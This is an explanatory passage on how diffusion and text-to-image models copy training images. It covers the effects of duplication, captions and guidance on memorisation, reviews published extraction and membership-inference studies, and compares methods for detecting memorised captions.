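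A removal test can miss copying when the training set contains duplicates. If a network copies a photograph that occurs 100 times in its training set, removing one occurrence leaves 99, and the output stays the same, as it would for a picture that doesn't depend on any single image.

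## Copies from text-to-image models: duplicates, captions and guidance

The exact solution reproduces every training image equally often. Stable Diffusion reproduces very few of its training images, but for those few, the right caption can produce the same picture from almost any starting noise. The formula used so far doesn't include captions or repeated images, so it can't explain either fact.

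### The early searches

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the best-known search for copied training images. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model tested, has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million captioned images, too many to test one by one. The researchers therefore chose the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they looked for captions that repeatedly produced the same one and compared the results with the training images. In 94 cases, the root-mean-square difference between the generated picture and the training image was below 15% of the brightness range. Inspection by eye raised the total to 109, about one in 3,200 of the images they tried.

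Of the copied images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, but 100 images make up only about one in a million of that set.

The same group ran smaller searches on Imagen, a non-public Google model with 2 billion parameters, and on networks they trained on CIFAR-10. For both text-to-image models, they also searched for copies of the training images most isolated from the rest, as measured by CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text.

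| Model | Images searched | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 most isolated | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most isolated | 3 |
| 16 CIFAR-10 networks, no captions | The whole collection | 1,280 |

Nasr and colleagues attribute Imagen's higher copying rate to its size, longer training and smaller dataset. The rates for duplicated images, 2.3% against 0.03%, probably exaggerate the difference, since the Imagen search covered only the top 1,000. The isolated images make a fairer comparison, and Imagen copied more of those too. The three it copied each occurred only once in the training set, as we would expect from Merger and Goldt's account of isolated images.

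The 1,280 CIFAR-10 images are 2.5% of the collection, whereas Gu and colleagues found no copies when they trained on all 50,000. Several differences explain this. Each of the 16 networks saw only a random half of CIFAR-10, and together they generated about a million pictures, while each of Gu and colleagues' checks used 10,000. The one-third rule also misses copies of an image that occurs twice, and CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates. Nasr and colleagues instead compared the distance to the nearest training image with the average distance to the 50 nearest, an average that a single duplicate hardly changes.

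Even if a network never generates a training image, its loss on that image can show that it was trained on it. Nasr and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network's loss on an image with the losses of other networks, some trained on that image and some not. This let them recognise 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The comparison worked best at moderate noise, between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000. The images easiest to recognise looked unlike anything else in the collection, while the hardest all had an identical copy in it.

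Text-to-image models also copy parts of training images. Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues had already shown, in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, that a generated picture can reproduce a layout, a background or a single object while the rest is new. Their follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, identified duplication, very specific captions and visually simple images as causes. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found more of these partial copies, which he called template copies. He also obtained copies from Midjourney, a commercial system whose training set is secret.

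Webster describes heavy duplication as apparently necessary for copying but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is easy to accept. He cites a count in which almost a third of the two billion images collected for Stable Diffusion, or hundreds of millions, were near-duplicates, yet the search of the most duplicated ones found 109 copies. The claim that it is necessary is too strong, given the three isolated images that Imagen copied.

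### Newer models

Few studies have counted copies in models released since. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a deduplicated collection, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copies are much rarer in models trained this way. Many captions that previously triggered copying now produce images with low similarity to the source, so the study tests version 2.0 only on template copies.

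*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, gives the most direct evidence that deduplication caused the drop. It compares models trained with and without near-duplicates (images with SSCD similarity above 0.5), searching for copies of the 350,000 most duplicated images as Nasr and colleagues had done. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of potential copies to a fifth. These models were built for the experiment, so the result is not a count for Stable Diffusion 3 itself.

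Most later work starts from Webster's list of captions and so tests the same models he did. *Broken Memories* (2026) tests a detection method on 500 known captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and 219 for version 2.1. Neither it nor the other detection and guidance studies below measure how often SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX copy training images. The rate for current image models is therefore largely unknown. A lower rate is a reasonable guess only for models whose developers removed duplicates carefully.

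### What duplication changes

Suppose a training image y occurs k times. Its k terms in the exact denoiser are identical, so before normalisation their combined weight is

k exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) = exp(−(‖x − y‖² − 2σ² ln k)/(2σ²))

Repeating an image k times therefore has the same effect as reducing its squared distance from every noisy image by 2σ² ln k. For 100 copies, the reduction is 9.2σ². At σ = 10 that is about 920, more than half the typical squared distance between two CIFAR-10 photographs. At σ = 1 it is about 9, which hardly matters.

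The advantage looks large at high noise, but it moves the takeover only a little. In Biroli and colleagues' calculation, the k copies multiply Z₁ by k, which is equivalent to dividing the size of the training set by k:

σ_C ≈ s √(d/(2 ln(N/k)))

With 160 million images and k = 100, the collapse comes at a noise level 15% higher. The exact solution would also generate the image k times as often as any other, but that is still less than once in a million samples. The exact solution copies all the other images too, so it does not explain why a model would copy only the duplicated ones.

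That reason has to come from how networks learn. By the scorelet argument, a network should learn an image that occurs k times about k times sooner. At 300 steps per training image, a model trained on 160 million images would then start to copy an image with 100 duplicates after 480 million steps, which is far longer than any real training run. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that 100 duplicates would not be enough on their own. In a text-to-image model, the caption provides the additional help.

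Duplication also changes what a perfect model should do. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) describe images by their local dimension, the number of independent ways an image can vary and still belong to the distribution. The number is high for a face, but a logo that appears identically on thousands of websites has a local dimension of zero. If the same picture keeps turning up in independent draws from the population, the population must give that exact picture positive probability, so a model that learned the population perfectly would reproduce it.

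Ross and colleagues call this data-driven memorisation. They distinguish it from memorisation caused by overfitting, in which the model lets an image vary in fewer ways than the population does. To demonstrate both, they trained a diffusion model on 100 points drawn from a distribution that mixes a circle with a single point at its centre. The model correctly copied the centre point, but it also copied an isolated training point on a sparse stretch of the circle, where it should have produced a spread of new points. More data would stop the copying on the circle, but only a change to the training distribution would stop the copying of the centre point.

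### What a caption leaves in the mixture

A model that receives a caption c is trying to solve a smaller problem. The exact denoiser becomes

D(x, σ, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, summed only over training images with caption c

where the weights sum to 1 within that group. If just one training image has the caption, its weight is 1 whatever x and σ are. The denoiser returns that image even from pure noise, so no takeover happens as the noise falls, because the image dominates from the start.

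Captions collected from the web are often long and nearly unique, so this formula predicts that a text-to-image model will return the matching training image for most of its training captions. Real models do this for very few captions, so the conditional formula overstates copying, as the formula without captions does. How much a model copies again depends on how closely its network approximates the formula.

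Gu and colleagues found that adding class labels made their CIFAR-10 networks copy more, and that random labels had about the same effect as true ones. Copying therefore depended on the number of labels rather than their meaning. With 5,000 training images that all shared one label, about 10% of the output was copies. With 1,000 random labels, or about five images per label, more than 90% was.

The rise from zero to more than 65% on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images happened within 12,000 passes through the data, in the extreme case where every image had its own label. The networks with and without labels had the same training images, design and kind of loss. The labels added nothing that would help to draw a picture, so they served only as keys under which the network could store the images.

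Dodson and colleagues' danger zone, where a single image dominates while the shells still cover new samples, may explain why a key is so effective. Labels make a single image dominate at higher noise. The collapse formula gives a threshold of about σ = 6.7 for a group of 5,000 images and about σ = 15 for a group of five, and a unique label removes the upper limit. The shells of all images overlap almost completely at those noise levels, so whatever the network learns there applies to every new sampling path that starts with the same label. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and nobody has run the swap experiment on a network with unique labels.

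Captions had a similar effect when Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the ten classes of Imagenette. They gave every image either the caption "a picture" or one that also named its class.

| Training images | Copies with one caption for all | Copies with ten class captions |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22.0% | 46.9% |
| 800 | 7.3% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.2% |

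Ten captions were enough to double or triple copying. Pretraining on a vast collection did not protect against memorising the new images. Training only a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA that needs less computation, sharply reduced copying, and the smallest version produced no copies at any of these sizes.

*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a theory of the case in which every training image has its own condition. It uses the same kind of two-layer network as Bonnaire and colleagues, with the condition as an extra input, and Gaussian data, a chosen part of which is revealed by the condition. Kim and Lee calculate the training loss exactly in the limit of high dimension. The loss falls as the network gets wider and as the condition gets more informative, so copying begins in smaller networks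 when the condition is more informative.

For large networks and datasets, the calculation separates into two factors: the share of training samples that the network has not fitted, and the variation in the image that the condition leaves open. The first depends on the network's width and the amount of data but not on the condition. A better condition therefore shrinks only the second, which leaves the network less to memorise. Kim and Lee point out that when the condition determines some directions of the image perfectly, a measure relative to the unexplained variation would not change. They measure memorisation over the whole image because people recognise a copy by comparing whole images.

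They also trained U-Nets on 32,768 CelebA portraits at 32 × 32 pixels, with a shrunken or noisy version of each portrait as its condition. When given an 8 × 8 thumbnail of a training portrait, the network returned that portrait, and it didn't need to be as wide as with coarser thumbnails. With 2 × 2 thumbnails, copying was rare at every width they tried. All networks trained for 200,000 steps, or about six per image, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues saw copies without any condition after 300 steps per image. Part of this gap arises because an 8 × 8 thumbnail already contains much of a 32 × 32 portrait.

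Almost all the copying happened with conditions used in training. With thumbnails of unseen portraits, fewer than 0.2% of the samples were copies in every setting but one. Wider networks had a different fault on these thumbnails, which Kim and Lee call malign generalisation. Their average prediction for an unseen thumbnail improved, but their samples for it became nearly identical even though many faces would have fitted it, so a model can lose variety without copying.

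The theory assumes independent training pairs and excludes duplicates and repeated captions. It also leaves out guidance, which nearly every text-to-image system uses.

### Guidance and the first step

As a formula, the guided prediction at each step is

D_g = D₀ + g(D_c − D₀)

D_c is the prediction with the caption, D₀ the prediction without it, and g the guidance scale, for which 7.5 is a common setting. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, follow a memorised caption through sampling under this rule. (They are a different group from the Kim and Lee of the theory above.)

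At the first step the input is pure noise. If the network has a low training loss on a caption and its image y at the highest noise level, then D_c is already close to y. Kim and colleagues prove this with a short bound. An error in the estimated noise becomes σ times larger in the estimated image, so the chance that D_c misses y by more than r is at most

σ² × (expected squared error of the noise estimate) / r²

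The bound holds for noisy versions of y, but at very high noise these are almost indistinguishable from pure noise, so it carries over to fresh starts. Without a caption, nothing in the input identifies y, and D₀ is close to μ, the average of the training images. The guided prediction is therefore about

μ + g(y − μ)

which lies 7.5 times as far from the average as y does, in the same direction.

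The sampler mixes this overshoot into the noisy image, which the next step feeds to both predictions, so the caption indirectly affects D₀, the prediction made without it. To estimate how strong this effect can be from the exact formula, suppose the average image is zero and the noisy image is ay + σn instead of y + σn. For a rival image equally far from the average and roughly at right angles to y, the first term of log(w₁/wⱼ) becomes aD²/(2σ²). If guidance makes a 7.5 times larger, this term also grows 7.5 times, as it would if the noise level were 2.7 times lower. So y can take over D₀ at much higher noise than it would on an unguided path.

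The overshoot does not spoil the copy, because it disappears once the two predictions agree. At the last step the remaining error is

(D_c − y) + (g − 1)(D_c − D₀)

If both predictions equal y, the result is y for any guidance scale. If they still differ, guidance multiplies the difference by 6.5.

Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 20 pictures from each of 446 captions on Webster's list. They classed 135 captions as memorised because at least one picture had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the paired training image. For these captions, the captioned prediction was closer to the training image from the first step and got much closer over the next few. For the other 311, it drifted further away. The prediction without a caption started near the average image in both groups. The gap between the two predictions rose to a single early peak and then shrank, and it was larger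 for memorised captions over most of the path.

These measurements fit the proposed mechanism, but they compare captions that differ in how well the model has fitted them. An intervention by Anubhav Jain and colleagues (2025) gives stronger evidence that the early steps matter. They prevented copying by sampling without guidance at first and switching it on only after a transition point. Webster also found that popular models can reproduce a training image in a single sampling step, as one would expect if the model's prediction given the caption is nearly right from the start.

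The first version of Kim and colleagues' paper argued that overfitting alone does not explain copying, because guidance pushes the predictions too far towards the training image early in sampling. The current version drops that claim from its main text and starts from a low training loss on the image-caption pair. The newer position is easier to defend, because guidance can exaggerate only a difference that the network has learned, and a network that returns one particular photograph when given a caption and pure noise has overfitted that pair.

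For memorised captions, the shrinking of the noise explains little about how one image is singled out, because that image already dominates at the first and noisiest step. The low noise levels only finish a picture that the early steps have settled. Dodson and colleagues found that in networks without captions, whether a sample becomes a copy is determined at medium noise levels, so captions and guidance appear to move this point even earlier. The mixture formula remains correct, since a mixture with one image in it is still the exact solution.

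### Measuring the basin

Because a memorised caption affects the first prediction, one can look for it without generating a picture. Yuxin Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed the simplest signal, the size of the caption-dependent part of the score, which is

‖D_c − D₀‖ / σ²

For a memorised caption at high noise, the signal is about ‖y − μ‖/σ². For an ordinary caption, D_c blends the many pictures that fit, and this blend lies nearer the average, so the signal is weaker. The signal is clearest early in sampling. Kim and colleagues note that a small gap later on can mean either that both predictions have reached the training image or that neither is near it.

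Dongjae Jeon and colleagues (2025) added the curvature of the log density to the analysis. When a caption leaves only one possible image, the variance term drops out of the slope formula, which gives the sharpest peak possible at that noise level. Jeon and colleagues showed that the size of the score estimates the total curvature at medium and high noise, which explains why Wen and colleagues' signal works. They improved the signal by computing curvature information directly.

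Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) argue in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* that the size of the score is less informative at low noise. The peak is then much steeper in some directions than in others, because a picture can change in some ways and not in others, and a single number combines them all. They therefore also use the score's direction. If the caption and the rest of the score both point to the same training image, the caption-dependent part should line up with the score computed without a caption. They measure the angle between the two at the lowest noise level and add the size of the caption-dependent part at the highest.

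Asthana and Belagiannis's method gives the network only pure noise, setting the noise-level input first to the highest value and then to the lowest. This makes it fast, but pure noise never appears with the lowest noise level in training, so the low-noise measurement describes the network's response to an unfamiliar input and not the shape of the basin around a training image. The theorem they use to justify the angle concerns points near the image, so the evidence for the method is its performance, not the theorem.

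They compared it with the two earlier methods on 500 memorised captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0, each against 500 ordinary captions. The table shows the share of memorised captions each method detects when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. "Starts" is the number of different noise images per caption.

| Signal | Version 1.4, one start | Version 1.4, four starts | Version 2.0, one start | Version 2.0, four starts | Seconds for ten captions (version 1.4, one start) |
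|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (Wen and colleagues) | 89.6% | 94.4% | 73.9% | 87.6% | 0.4 |
| Curvature (Jeon and colleagues) | 90.8% | 98.2% | 74.0% | 89.5% | 5.4 |
| Size and angle (Asthana and Belagiannis) | 93.5% | 98.4% | 79.1% | 89.0% | 1.1 |

A fourth method, based on how the network distributes its attention over the words of the caption, detected at most 13% at this threshold. The other methods differ little. With four starts on version 1.4, the angle method detects one more caption in 500 than the curvature method, and on version 2.0 it detects slightly fewer. Its main advantage is speed.

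These detection figures look better than they would in use, for two reasons. First, half or nearly a third of the captions were memorised, depending on the test, whereas users hardly ever type such captions. If one caption in 10,000 triggered a copy, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms for every copy it caught. Second, the detection rates count captions with a history of copying, whether or not they produced a copy in the test. The memorised captions come from Webster's list, and only 135 of the 446 that Kim and colleagues tried gave a picture above their similarity threshold, though some of the rest may produce template copies.

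Ross and colleagues instead estimate the local dimension that the model has learned, which Achilli and colleagues infer from the slope of the score. This dimension should be zero for an exact copy and small for a template copy, such as a poster whose layout is fixed but whose colours can vary. Measuring the distance to a training image would miss template copies.

Ross and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare 86 images that the model copies exactly with about 4,250 others from LAION, COCO and a set of game characters. The copied images had lower estimated dimensions, whether or not the estimate used the caption. The size signal separated the groups more clearly, but it needs the caption, while the dimension can flag a training image without it. Their method is not in the table because they show the distributions but don't give a detection rate.

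Simple images are the main source of error, because a plain object on a plain background can vary in few ways whether or not the model has memorised it. On CIFAR-10, the exact copies matched simple training images, which suggests that much of that copying is data-driven. The partial copies came from images of ordinary complexity, but the model had learned too low a dimension for them, as it would if it had overfitted.

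Changing a caption to weaken these signals also reduces copying. Ross and colleagues had a language model rephrase the words that contributed most to the signal. This made the pictures less similar to the training image, and they matched the caption better than when words were changed at random. Choosing words by local dimension worked no better than choosing them by the simpler size signal. When they instead adjusted the caption's numerical representation to raise the dimension directly, some pictures turned into chaotic textures, which have a high dimension but aren't realistic.
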